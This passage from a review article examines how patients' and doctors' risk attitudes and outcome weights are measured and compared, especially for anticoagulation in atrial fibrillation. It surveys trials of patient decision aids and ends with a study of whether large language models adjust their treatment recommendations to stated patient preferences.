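An attitude questionnaire is quicker than any of these methods, and Birch and colleagues had one in mind for breast screening. Patients rate how far they agree with general statements, such as that they would accept some danger for a chance of better health. The answers can rank people from cautious to bold, but the scores have no units. Software cannot turn "5 out of 7" into a treatment threshold unless somebody has first compared the scores with real choices.

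Questionnaire scores may not match preferences measured in other ways. A short questionnaire for cancer patients, with four items on quality of life and four on length of life, was practical in several groups of patients. The items in each set were reasonably consistent with one another, with Cronbach's alphas (a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1) of 0.68 and 0.79. But the scores were not associated with time trade-off utilities in the same kind of patients, although the questionnaire's developers had expected them to be. This questionnaire is about how patients weigh outcomes. One about risk would have the further problem that a person's attitude to risk can differ between activities, so someone who drives fast may still be frightened of surgery.

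Any measure should also give about the same result if the patient answers again. When Lipman and colleagues repeated some questions within a session, the new answers were strongly related to the originals, but for several questions the average had shifted significantly. More worryingly, Stiggelbout and colleagues used two interviewers who followed the same script, but one obtained an average exponent of 0.65 and the other 0.87. With only 26 patients, the difference could have been chance (p = 0.08), although the researchers could not explain it by differences between the patients. They suggested that people who are unsure of their preferences may be easily influenced by the interviewer.

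Risk attitudes may also change with illness. The men who had had chemotherapy were more cautious than those who had not, with average exponents of 0.68 and 0.92. This difference was not statistically significant either, and the men who needed chemotherapy had more serious disease. If the difference is real, a risk profile that a patient completed before falling ill could be out of date by the time a recommender uses it.

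An interviewer can avoid relying on an outdated profile by asking about the decision the patient faces now. In a treatment trade-off, the interviewer describes two real options and changes the benefit of one until the patient switches. In *Using a treatment-tradeoff method to elicit preferences*, Brundage, Davidson and colleagues evaluated this kind of method as a way to help people with lung cancer decide on their treatment.

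The arthritis patient could say how likely a cure would have to be before she agreed to the operation without knowing anything about utilities. Her answer would combine her outcome weights and her risk attitude, which the doctor would need to separate only to advise her on a different decision. Suppose she later develops a worse illness, with a utility of 0.40, and can have an operation with an even chance of curing or killing her. With a risk function of p^2.2, the operation is worth 0.22 and she should refuse it, but with p^1.1, it is worth 0.47 and she should accept. Her answers about arthritis fit both functions, so the doctor would have to ask her again.

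## Do clinicians and patients weigh risks differently?

Whose risk tolerance a recommendation uses matters mainly if doctors and patients weigh risks differently. Researchers have repeatedly compared the two groups in atrial fibrillation, the condition patients in the Newcastle trial had. Anyone who recommends a blood thinner for it has to decide how many severe bleeds are worth accepting to prevent a stroke.

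### Strokes against bleeds

Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, interviewed 63 physicians who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 patients in Nova Scotia, Canada. The patients had heart disease that put them at high risk of atrial fibrillation, but none had ever taken warfarin. The researchers wanted patients who had not yet decided whether to take it, because people who have decided may reinterpret the risks to fit their choice.

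The interviewers explained that 12 in 100 untreated patients would have a stroke within two years and 3 would have a severe bleed, typically a non-fatal one in the gut. Warfarin would reduce the strokes to 4 and raise the bleeds to 5. The interviewers then held one of these effects constant and varied the other until the person's answer changed.

When the number of bleeds was fixed, patients wanted warfarin to prevent at least 1.8 strokes per 100 people on average, while physicians wanted 2.5. To prevent a single stroke, 74% of the patients would take it, but only 38% of the physicians would recommend it. When the benefit was fixed at 8 fewer strokes, patients would accept 17.4 extra bleeds and physicians 10.3. The real gap was probably wider, because the questions stopped at 22 extra bleeds and 57% of the patients accepted that many.

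The study has some weaknesses. One researcher interviewed all the patients and another all the physicians, and none of the patients had ever had a stroke or a severe bleed. Tom Fahey's commentary, printed with the study, notes that people who have bled on warfarin report a lower quality of life. However, the physicians who saw the most patients with atrial fibrillation accepted more bleeds than their colleagues, which put them closer to the patients.

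Later studies conflict on whether there is a gap between clinicians and patients. Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues asked 96 outpatients and 96 physicians how many more bleeds they would tolerate with warfarin than with aspirin to prevent 3 strokes in 100 people. The median answer was 10 in both groups (*Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation*, 2015).

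*Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* (Okumura, Inoue and colleagues, 2015) reports a discrete choice experiment with 152 patients and 164 physicians. Patients gave a disabling stroke 2.6 times the weight of a major bleed outside the skull, while physicians gave the two equal weight. Compared with a less serious bleed, patients gave the stroke 16 times the weight and physicians gave it 2.7 times.

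*Physician and Patient Preferences for Oral Anticoagulation Therapy Decision Making* (Kılıckesmez, Aras and colleagues, 2024) reports a Turkish survey in which 230 patients and 194 cardiologists repeatedly picked the most and least important features of a blood thinner. Both groups put preventing strokes first and avoiding major bleeds second. Patients gave more weight than cardiologists to practical matters, such as whether an antidote exists and how often they would need blood tests.

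Dividing the weight on strokes by the weight on bleeds gives a rough comparison:

| Study | Severe bleeds as bad as one stroke: patients | Severe bleeds as bad as one stroke: physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Devereaux and colleagues, warfarin | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Devereaux and colleagues, aspirin | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Alonso-Coello and colleagues | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Okumura and colleagues | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Kılıckesmez and colleagues | 2.9 | 3.2 |

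The ratios depend heavily on the question asked. The people in Nova Scotia accepted nearly as many bleeds from aspirin, which prevents 3 strokes, as from warfarin, which prevents 8, so their aspirin ratios are much higher. The Turkish figures compare shares of importance and involve no probabilities. Nearly all the Turkish patients were already taking a blood thinner, which Devereaux and colleagues deliberately avoided in their own sample.

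Drug company employees worked on two of the studies. The Japanese team included employees of Janssen and Bayer. Five of the ten Turkish authors worked for Pfizer, and the other five received honoraria from it. Evidence that patients fear strokes more than bleeds would benefit a company that sells blood thinners. But the Nova Scotia study, funded by a heart charity, found a gap, while the Turkish study found almost none, so commercial interest does not explain which studies found one.

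### Averages and individuals

A difference between averages may affect few decisions. If warfarin prevents 68% of strokes whatever a patient's starting risk, it prevents 1.8 strokes per 100 people with an untreated two-year risk of 2.6%, and 2.5 per 100 people with a risk of 3.7%. The average patient and the average physician in Nova Scotia would therefore disagree only about people whose risk is between 2.6% and 3.7%. At the 12% risk in the interviews, both would choose warfarin.

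Individuals differed much more. Fahey reports that physicians' thresholds ranged from 1 to 6 strokes prevented and patients' from 1 to 11. By the same calculation, the physicians' thresholds correspond to untreated risks of 1.5% to 8.8%, so a patient with a 5% risk could get opposite advice from two physicians. The patient who wanted 11 strokes prevented would refuse warfarin even at a 12% risk, where it prevents only 8, although that exceeds every physician's stroke threshold.

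The variation among patients and among doctors therefore matters more for a recommender than the gap between the two groups. If patients minded strokes more than doctors do, a developer could lower the treatment threshold for everyone, but no single threshold would suit both a patient who would accept treatment to prevent 1 stroke and one who would accept it only to prevent 11. Alonso-Coello and colleagues found that patients and physicians would accept the same median number of extra bleeds, but patients' answers ranged from 0 to 100 and physicians' from 0 to 50. One cluster of patients would accept more than 35, and there was no matching cluster of physicians.

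Some of this spread is probably noise, because at least one physician in Nova Scotia gave inconsistent answers. That physician would accept no more than 1 extra bleed to prevent 8 strokes, yet the stroke thresholds of all the physicians implied that they would accept 2 extra bleeds to prevent 6 strokes. Devereaux and colleagues interviewed each person only once, but they cite several studies in which such thresholds stayed stable over time.

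### Fear of strokes or dislike of risk

These studies mostly measure outcome weights and provide little evidence about risk attitude. Someone with atrial fibrillation may have a stroke or a bleed with or without warfarin, so a cautious person has no safe option. Suppose a patient considers a stroke twice as bad as a bleed. If she is risk-neutral, she will accept up to 16 extra bleeds to prevent 8 strokes. With the cautious risk function r(p) = p², she will accept about 17. If she is instead risk-neutral and considers a stroke three times as bad, she will accept 24. An ordinary difference in risk attitude therefore has much too small an effect to explain why patients accepted 17.4 bleeds and physicians 10.3.

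Physicians may also give bleeds more weight than patients do, because a doctor may feel responsible for a bleed on a drug they prescribed but blame the disease for a stroke in an untreated patient. *Patients’ and clinicians’ perceptions of oral anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation* (Osasu, Cooper and Mitchell, 2021) reviewed 34 studies and found that the most frequent theme was physicians' anxiety about causing a bleed, especially in patients prone to falls. Two of the studies reported that doctors under-prescribed the newer blood thinners for the same reason.

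Bovens would allow doctors some extra caution on a patient's behalf, but his argument does not clearly justify withholding the drug, because that makes a stroke more likely and most patients consider a stroke worse than a bleed. A doctor who withholds the drug to avoid blame for a bleed is putting their own conscience ahead of the patient's interests.

### No common direction in other diseases

The most extensive comparison outside heart disease is a review of 37 cancer studies by Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*. In the choice experiments, patients tended to rank the health benefit and the process of treatment higher than physicians did, and physicians ranked side effects higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the other studies that patients would accept more risk of side effects, or less benefit, than physicians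 would. But the individual thresholds they collected point in several directions:

| Choice | Threshold | Physicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rectal cancer, Canada: avoiding surgery that leaves a permanent colostomy | Highest acceptable chance of regrowth in five years | 5% | 20% |
| Bowel cancer, Australia: chemoradiotherapy instead of surgery with a colostomy | Highest acceptable risk of death | 17% | 6% |
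| Bowel cancer, Australia: surgery without chemotherapy | Highest acceptable risk of death | 13% | 21% |
| Womb cancer, Netherlands: surgery without internal radiotherapy | Highest acceptable chance of recurrence in five years | 10% | 2% |
| Womb cancer, Netherlands: adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy | Smallest worthwhile gain in five-year survival | 5 points | 10 points |
| Lung cancer, Australia: adding chemotherapy | Survival rate needed, if 50% survive without it | 55% | 55% |

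The Canadian patients would take more risk than their doctors to avoid an operation and a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. The Australian patients, who faced nearly the same choice in a study 15 years earlier, would take much less. Dutch patients were more reluctant than doctors to leave out internal radiotherapy, but wanted twice as much benefit before adding chemotherapy. A developer could not correct for these differences with a general rule that patients are bolder or more cautious than doctors. More than half of the 37 studies used convenience samples, so the participants may not have been typical.

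Reviews across several diseases also find no consistent pattern in how clinicians and patients differ. Zhang and colleagues summarise one in which healthcare providers gave more weight to outcomes such as mortality, and patients to matters such as waiting time. This is nearly the opposite of the cancer finding about which group ranks the health benefit higher. Fahey's commentary describes differences between patients and professionals as hard to predict and often specific to one condition.

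Doctors can sometimes predict what patients as a group want. *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy* compared patients' choices between treatments with physicians' beliefs about what patients prefer, and found that the two corresponded closely. But the physicians were describing patients in general, and a doctor who is right about the average patient can still misjudge an individual.

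### When people choose for someone else

Experiments on choosing for other people come closer to measuring risk attitude, because the treatments and their odds stay the same and only the person receiving them changes. The behavioural scientist Peter Ubel asked more than 700 American primary-care doctors to choose between two treatments, one of which carried a higher risk of death. Some doctors considered cancer and others flu. They were more willing to take the riskier treatment themselves than to recommend it (BenefitsPRO, *Doctors choose riskier care for themselves*, 2011). Ubel warned that when patients ask "What would you do?", the answer reflects the doctor's values and not necessarily the patient's.

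Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. Overall, people took about as much risk for others as for themselves. In medical decisions, though, they took less risk for others, by about 0.3 standard deviations. This is a small effect, equivalent to the average person choosing for someone else being more cautious than about 62% of people choosing for themselves. The estimate fell to about 0.2 when Batteux and colleagues adjusted for studies that might not have been published. People took more risk for others in decisions about relationships, and there was no overall difference in decisions about money.

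Another meta-analysis, Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), also found little or no difference on average. That average is not much use to a developer if it results from caution about health offsetting risk-taking in relationships.

Batteux and colleagues' data do not support their suggestion that people are more cautious for a relative or friend than for a stranger. The difference in medical choices was statistically significant only for people close to the chooser, but the estimate for strangers was slightly larger (0.32 against 0.26) and rested on only four results. The medical choices were all hypothetical, and the recipients had no say in them. A patient can refuse a recommender's advice, but Batteux and colleagues excluded studies of advice.

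People may choose more cautiously for others than they expect those others would choose for themselves. Strough, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived Social Norms Guide Health Care Decisions for Oneself and Others*, gave 2,037 Americans hypothetical choices between a safer treatment with a good chance of a mild improvement and a riskier one with a moderate chance of a large improvement. They randomly assigned each participant to make or predict the choice for themselves, a loved one or a distant acquaintance. Participants who predicted the choice expected other people to take about as much risk as they would themselves, but those who made the choice took less risk for others than for themselves.

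Ignorance of what the other person wants is therefore at most part of the explanation. Participants who thought their family and friends approved of avoiding health risks were less likely to choose the risky treatment, and this perceived norm predicted choices better than empathy did. A doctor who defers to the patient by asking "What would this patient choose?" may thus arrive at a riskier treatment than one who instead asks "What should I choose for this patient?"

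Medical training may add to the caution, or cautious people may be more likely to choose medicine. In *Risk attitudes in medical decisions for others*, Arrieta, García Prado and colleagues (2017) asked 257 students to choose between treatments as if they were physicians. The students were risk-averse in every health context, though to different degrees, and those taking health-related degrees were more risk-averse than the rest. They became less risk-averse when their choices brought real rewards to patients. Hypothetical studies, including the medical ones in Batteux and colleagues' analysis, may therefore overstate how cautious people are when deciding for others.

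If doctors recommend safer treatments than they would choose for themselves, a recommender trained on their recommendations would reproduce a risk tolerance that may match neither the doctors' own nor their patients'.

### Doctors' attitudes and the care they give

Doctors who see similar patients often treat them differently. *The impact of variation in out-of-hours doctors’ referral practices* found that, among out-of-hours doctors in Norway, the quarter who referred patients to hospital most often did so at more than twice the rate of the quarter who did so least. The study names risk tolerance as an important reason and suggests that doctors who refer less may be more willing to wait and see. Patients sent to hospital by high-referring doctors were more likely to leave without a specific diagnosis and less likely to die within 30 days, as expected if those doctors referred more people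 who were not seriously ill.

Doctors say they order some tests out of caution. *Why clinicians overtest* describes an American survey in which the most common reasons for ordering tests of little value included a desire to reduce uncertainty (84%) and "just to be safe" (78%). It also describes a study in which more than half of 1,029 emergency physicians tested at a lower probability of disease than the evidence on the test and the disease would justify.

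Several studies have also compared doctors' scores on risk questionnaires with the care they give. *Medical decision‐making under risk and uncertainty* summarises findings that risk-averse emergency doctors admit more patients with chest pain and order more scans for abdominal pain. In one study, risk-seeking doctors admitted fewer of the chest-pain patients who turned out not to be having a heart attack. *Determinants of Medical Practice Variation Among Primary Care Physicians* lists further studies that link risk aversion to more laboratory tests, referrals and intensive-care admissions, but notes that none of these studies had measured how much of the variation between doctors is explained by risk aversion.

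Other studies found no link between doctors' risk aversion and their decisions. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* reviews a study in which pediatric emergency doctors with high risk aversion admitted 31.1% of patients and those with low risk aversion admitted 30.1%. A survey of cardiologists and general practitioners found no significant association between risk aversion and ordering heart tests, although *Why clinicians overtest* attributes this to the survey's small sample.

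In *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*, Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024) matched questionnaires from 691 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts with 392,676 visits. They used each patient's age, sex, diagnosis and other details to predict how many patients each clinician would admit, then compared the predictions with actual admissions. More risk-tolerant clinicians admitted slightly fewer patients than predicted, with a correlation of −0.09. The square of that correlation is about 0.008, so risk tolerance accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Stress from uncertainty, fear of malpractice claims and a need for definite answers were not significantly associated with admissions.

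The questionnaire may partly explain this. Its questions were about risk in general, not medicine, and the clinicians answered them in 2020, more than two years after the last of the visits. Clinicians' caution also varied by disease. One who admitted an unusually large share of patients with chest pain often did the same for fainting, but not necessarily for pneumonia or urinary infections, so a single caution score for each clinician would miss these differences.

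Whatever its cause, the variation is large enough to matter to patients. A clinician at the 25th percentile of the ranking admitted 36% of patients, and one at the 75th admitted 48%. Differences in the patients' recorded characteristics did not fully explain this gap.

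## Do decision aids bring choices closer to what patients want?

When doctors treat similar patients differently, one remedy is to base each patient's treatment on that patient's priorities. Patient decision aids are the main attempt to do this, and the closest tested precedent for an AI recommender that follows a patient's preferences. They set out the options, give the chances of benefit and harm, and help patients work out what matters most to them. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* describes them as a supplement to a consultation, not a replacement for one.

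Atrial fibrillation has been a common subject for decision aids. According to *Systematic Review of Patient Decision Aids for Stroke Prevention Therapy*, the first decision aid for choosing a treatment to prevent strokes, tested in 1999, was an audio-booklet with a personalised worksheet. Newer aids are interactive. Ozanne, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of shared decision making strategies for stroke prevention*, tested an online aid that shows patients their own risks of a stroke and a bleed, then compares warfarin with newer blood thinners on bleeding, cost, daily routine and interactions with food.

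### Helping patients state their values

Some aids only describe the options vividly enough for patients to imagine living with them. Others include an exercise, and *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) describes several types. Patients may list pros and cons, rank the treatments' features, or divide a fixed number of points among those features. In "social matching", they watch several characters make the decision and pick the one they identify with. Other exercises include the standard gamble and the time trade-off.

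The most commonly tested type is multicriteria decision analysis, in which patients rate how much each outcome matters and a program calculates which option best fits their ratings. Suppose someone considering warfarin rates avoiding a stroke at 9 out of 10 and avoiding a severe bleed at 3. In the Nova Scotia interviews, warfarin prevented 8 strokes per 100 people and caused 2 bleeds. A simple program would give warfarin 72 points (8 × 9) for the strokes prevented and subtract 6 (2 × 3) for the bleeds caused, leaving 66 points in its favour.

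A sum like this is risk-neutral, because it has no term for risk attitude. The ratings can also mislead, because a patient may give bleeding a 10 for sounding terrible without considering that the drug adds only 2 bleeds per 100 people. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (van Til, Peay and colleagues) describes methods including swing weighting, which avoids this problem by asking patients how much it would matter to move from the worst level of each feature to the best.

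Witteman and colleagues found randomised trials of 43 such exercises. In the 11 studies they could pool, an exercise reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points, or one person in 25, compared with no exercise or only a description of the options. Only 22 of the 43 trials involved people who were facing the decision. In most of the others, participants imagined facing it.

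Multicriteria decision analysis did better than the other exercises at producing choices that fitted people's values. This may be partly circular. If a program shows people which option fits their ratings, and researchers then check their choices against those same ratings, anyone who follows the program's recommendation will score as well matched. Van Til and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of exercises that put numbers on preferences, but only 13 of the studies were experiments. They found the evidence on effectiveness limited and mixed, and concluded that no method had proved best.

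The exercises can also change what people say they value. In three trials on screening for bowel or prostate cancer, an exercise affected which feature of the test people called most important, but not whether they intended to be screened. A developer who asks patients to choose between pairs of options may therefore record different priorities from one who asks for ratings. But some exercises do affect decisions. Among 742 pregnant women with a previous caesarean, those who used a decision analysis were less uncertain about what to choose and more likely to have a vaginal birth.

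### The Cochrane review

The largest body of evidence concerns whole decision aids. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 randomised trials covering 71 different decisions and 107,698 participants. The trials compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials | Certainty |
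|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Choice matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about own values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |
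| Regret about the decision | No significant difference | 22 | High |

The aids lengthened consultations by only 1.5 minutes when doctor and patient used them together, and not at all when the patient used them beforehand.

The result most relevant to deference, how well choices match patients' values, comes from only a tenth of the trials. Cochrane gives this as the reason for its moderate confidence in the result. The lack of evidence on health outcomes is a bigger gap. Jordan (2024), in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare?*, notes that no trial in the review measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences, such as whether patients who most wanted to avoid a stroke went on to have fewer strokes, or whether those who most feared side effects had fewer of them.

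Regret is a poor substitute for measuring whether choices match what patients want, because people can be content with a treatment that suits them badly if they never learn how the alternative would have turned out. If aids saved many people from the wrong treatment, we might still expect their users to report less regret, but the review found no significant reduction.

### What counts as a match

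The 1.75-fold improvement in matching and the 4-point reduction in mismatches come from different comparisons. The first compares a whole aid with usual care, and the second compares using an exercise with not using one. The scoring also differs. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) explains that the trials in the Cochrane review most often used the multidimensional measure of informed choice. This measure counts a success only when a patient passes a knowledge test and also acts in line with their attitude, by accepting a medical test they feel positive about or declining one they feel negative about.

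Teaching patients facts can therefore raise the score without changing anyone's choice. Suppose an aid changes no one's choice, 80% of patients act in line with their attitude with or without it, and it raises the share who pass the knowledge test from 40% to 70%. If passing the test is unrelated to acting consistently, the share who do both rises from 32% (0.8 × 0.4) to 56% (0.8 × 0.7). That is a 1.75-fold increase, the same ratio as in the Cochrane review.

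The invented figures do not prove that this happened in the trials, but they show that the pooled result is compatible with no improvement in who gets which treatment. One trial that scored consistency separately fits this reading. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* reports that 94.2% of the women who used an interactive aid made choices consistent with their values, compared with 92.7% of those who did not. The difference was not significant, and the rate without the aid was already so high that there was little room to improve it.

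The pass mark for knowledge is arbitrary too. Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016), in *Common methods of measuring 'informed choice' in screening participation*, describe a study with 13 knowledge questions. The share of people counted as making an "informed choice" ranged from 19% to 88% as the researchers moved the pass mark between 8 and 13 correct answers. The questions also count equally, although someone who sees over-diagnosis as the main harm of screening would give it more weight than a minor detail.

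Attitude is a crude stand-in for values. In the Dutch study *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, women rated a mid-pregnancy ultrasound that checks for physical anomalies. They scored it from 1 to 5 on four scales: negative to positive, difficult to easy, frightening to not frightening, and not reassuring to reassuring. A total above 14 counted as a positive attitude and one below 10 as negative. A woman who gives the scan 4 for positive, 2 for easy, 1 for not frightening and 2 for reassuring has a total of 9, so her attitude is classed as negative. If she has the scan because she badly wants to know about any problem, the measure records a mismatch between her attitude and her choice, even though she did what she wanted.

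Measures of match can also overstate how well choices fit what patients want. *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, a trial protocol for people with multiple sclerosis, measures attitude to treatment with a single question straight after the last visit to the doctor. A patient whose doctor has just talked them into treatment will probably report a positive attitude to it, then take it, and so count as well matched. If the advice reflected the doctor's own risk attitude, the measure would attribute that attitude to the patient.

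Researchers have not agreed on a better measure. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* compares 16 systematic reviews and found that no two defined the same concept in the same way. In one of those reviews, 36 of 49 decision-aid trials measured knowledge, and only 12 measured whether patients' choices fit their values. In another, 43% of studies judged this fit by the treatment people said they preferred rather than the one they received.

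None of these measures isolates risk attitude. A cautious patient and a bold one may give the same answers about a test and then make opposite choices for good reasons, but the scoring would count one choice as a mistake. The trials provide strong evidence that decision aids inform people and involve them more, much weaker evidence that patients end up with treatments that suit the weight they give each outcome, and hardly any evidence about their risk attitudes.

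### Trials in atrial fibrillation

After dropping its standard-gamble arm, the DARTS II trial in Newcastle compared the shorter computer tool with paper guidelines. Thomson, Eccles and colleagues, in *A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment*, report the results for 109 patients choosing between warfarin and aspirin. One group used the tool with a doctor in a shared decision-making clinic. The other received direct advice from a doctor who followed the guidelines.

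Decisional conflict was slightly lower in the group that used the tool. The tool had a far larger effect on treatment. Among patients not already taking warfarin, 4 of 16 in the tool group started it, compared with 15 of 16 in the guideline group. Thomson and colleagues point out that the tool reduced the use of an effective treatment, which could lead to worse health.

Whether that counts against the tool depends on why the 12 or so extra patients refused warfarin. They may have understood the risks and preferred aspirin, in which case some people in the guideline group were taking a drug they would have turned down. Or the tool may have made warfarin sound worse than it was. There is some reason to suspect the second explanation, because most of the Nova Scotia patients wanted warfarin even for a small benefit. But the result comes from only 32 patients, and the doctor's behavior also differed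 between the groups.

In a Canadian trial called DAAFI, a decision aid moved treatment in the other direction. After three months, it had increased the share of patients receiving appropriate care by 12 percentage points relative to usual care, but the gain did not last. "Appropriate" meant suited to the patient's stroke risk according to guidelines, so every informed patient who declined a recommended drug would count as a failure. By that standard, DAAFI's aid looks successful and the Newcastle tool looks dangerous, but neither result shows whether more patients got what they wanted.

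Holbrook and colleagues (2007) studied how the presentation of a decision aid affects the decision. They asked 98 people aged 65 or over, without known atrial fibrillation, to use a decision board, a booklet with an audiotape or a computer program. The risks were drawn as pie charts or pictograms. Participants' knowledge improved with every format. They first chose between treatments labelled A, B and C, and 36% changed their choice when they learned that these were warfarin, aspirin and no treatment.

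The names may have reminded people of something relevant, such as a relative's bad experience with warfarin, or they may only have triggered a prejudice. McNeil and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they named the treatments for lung cancer. The designer of an aid has to decide whether the anonymous choice or the named one is closer to the patient's real preference. Measuring how well choices match stated values can't answer that, because each choice may fit the values the person states at the time.

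Ozanne and colleagues ran a much larger trial at six American academic medical centres and analysed 1,117 patients. They randomly assigned patients to use an aid before the visit or not, and clinicians to use a similar aid during the visit or not. Observers scored recordings of the visits for how much the clinician involved the patient. The scores averaged about 32 out of 100 with usual care and 44 with both aids. With both aids, patients answered 84% of the knowledge questions correctly, against 76% with usual care, and their decisional conflict was 6 points lower on a 100-point scale.

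Treatment hardly differed between the groups. Clinicians reported prescribing one of the newer blood thinners to 64% of patients in the usual-care group and to between 66% and 70% in the others. That gap mostly comes from differences in how many visits had no recorded discussion of stroke prevention, or had missing or unclassified answers. Without those visits, the figure is between 74% and 77% in all four groups. About seven in ten patients had already been taking a blood thinner for more than two months, and many may have been settled in their choice.

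Identical totals do not rule out better matching. If an aid led ten reluctant patients to stop a drug and ten others to start it, all twenty could be better off while the percentages stayed the same. Detecting this would require a record of what each patient valued, but the trial's listed outcomes did not include whether choices matched patients' values. When the researchers asked patients and clinicians separately which treatment they had chosen, their answers disagreed for nearly a quarter of patients, with or without an aid, which suggests that communication remained poor.

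### When patients' own utilities choose the drug

Protheroe and colleagues (2000) came closer to measuring how well choices match what patients want. They carried out a separate decision analysis for each patient, rather than giving patients information and observing what they chose. They combined each patient's own utilities and risks to calculate whether warfarin had the higher expected utility.

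Ninety-seven patients aged 70 to 85 with atrial fibrillation completed an analysis based on their own utilities. It favoured warfarin for 61% of them, considerably fewer than guidelines would have treated. According to *Optimal long-term antithrombotic management of atrial fibrillation*, 47% of the patients for whom the analysis favoured warfarin were not getting it. Following the guidelines more strictly would have helped those patients, but it would also have put others on warfarin when the analysis did not favour it.

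This is probably the clearest demonstration in atrial fibrillation that whose weighing is used affects real prescriptions. The result depends on the utilities being right, which the abandoned arm in Newcastle gives some reason to doubt, and the analysis doesn't account separately for risk attitude. The study compared three verdicts on the same people but didn't test whether those who followed their own analysis fared better.

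### Aids that use AI

Jayakumar and colleagues (2021) ran an early randomised trial of an AI-enabled decision aid for knee replacement in 129 people with knee osteoarthritis. One group received educational material. The other used the aid, which combined education with a preference exercise and a machine-learning estimate of each patient's outcome after surgery. The group using the aid scored 20 percentage points higher on a measure of decision quality.

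The AI in this aid supplied personalized probabilities and left the patient and surgeon to weigh them, much as Birch and colleagues recommend for breast screening. The trial cannot separate the effects of the probabilities and the preference exercise, because one group had both and the other had neither. The decision-quality questionnaire also includes a knowledge test, so part of the gain may reflect what patients learned.

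Trials like this were still a small part of the literature by mid-2025. In *AI and shared decision-making*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues (2026) searched for work published up to June 2025 and included only six experimental studies, half of them from 2024 or 2025, and five times as many conceptual papers. Six of the publications featured large language models. Giorgetti and colleagues list failure to consider patients' preferences among the main risks of using AI in shared decisions, but they also think it could help align recommendations with patients' values.

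Generative AI could remove some practical limits of older aids. A leaflet gives everyone the same explanation, whereas a language model can answer a patient's own questions and follow up on answers that seem inconsistent. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, an April 2026 viewpoint by Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, describes a study in which patients considering knee replacement saw generative AI as another source of information that could help them decide based on their own values. The viewpoint also cites evidence that patients may mistake a model's confident tone for accuracy.

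Having a doctor check the output may not be enough. Dullabh and colleagues describe an experiment in which primary-care doctors reviewed AI-written messages to patients that contained errors. More than half the doctors failed to find and correct all of them, and between 35% and 45% sent erroneous messages without edits. Trials of printed aids test fixed text that experts have already checked, but a generative aid writes new text for each patient. Researchers would therefore need to check a sample of its conversations for errors and slanted wording, as well as measure their effects.

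Personalisation creates a further problem for the trials. Dullabh and colleagues relay a concern that AI may limit people's exposure to important information and reinforce what they already believe. Suppose a patient says she dreads surgery because she thinks one patient in five dies of it, when the true figure is far lower. Advice tailored to her fear would lead her to avoid surgery, which would match her stated preference. A trial would expose the mistake only if it also tested her knowledge. Ghanouni and colleagues recommend reporting the answers to individual knowledge questions as well as the total, which would show readers whether patients like her understood the risk that decided their choice.

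## What current AI systems recommend, and whether stated preferences move them

In the growth hormone case, GPT-4's assessment changed with the role Yu and colleagues gave it. They count this flexibility as a strength, but also ask how far a model should adapt when a physician uses it to plan treatment. An insurer can write the instructions that set the model's role as easily as a parent can.

Showing a model how someone decides is less reliable than assigning it a role. Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, gave models a sample of clinical decisions to use as a guide. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 then became more consistent and agreed with Kohane more often. Claude agreed with him less often and departed from its own earlier answers.

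### Telling a model what the patient wants

In most consultations, a doctor describes the case and mentions something the patient said, without asking the model to play a role. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this situation with four models and two cases based on notes about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary-care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

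Basu added one statement from the patient to each case, or a note that the patient had stated no preferences. The 12 statements came in opposing pairs on six subjects: risk, length versus quality of life, cost, natural versus conventional treatment, the burden of treatment, and how much say the patient wanted in the decision. The cautious patient, for example, preferred the safest option even if it offered less benefit. Each model answered every combination once, which made 104 trials, and rated its recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

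In the table, the last two columns add each model's shift on the risk statements to its default score:

| Model | Default score | Average shift, all 12 statements | Moved as expected | Score for a risk-tolerant patient | Score for a cautious patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
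| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

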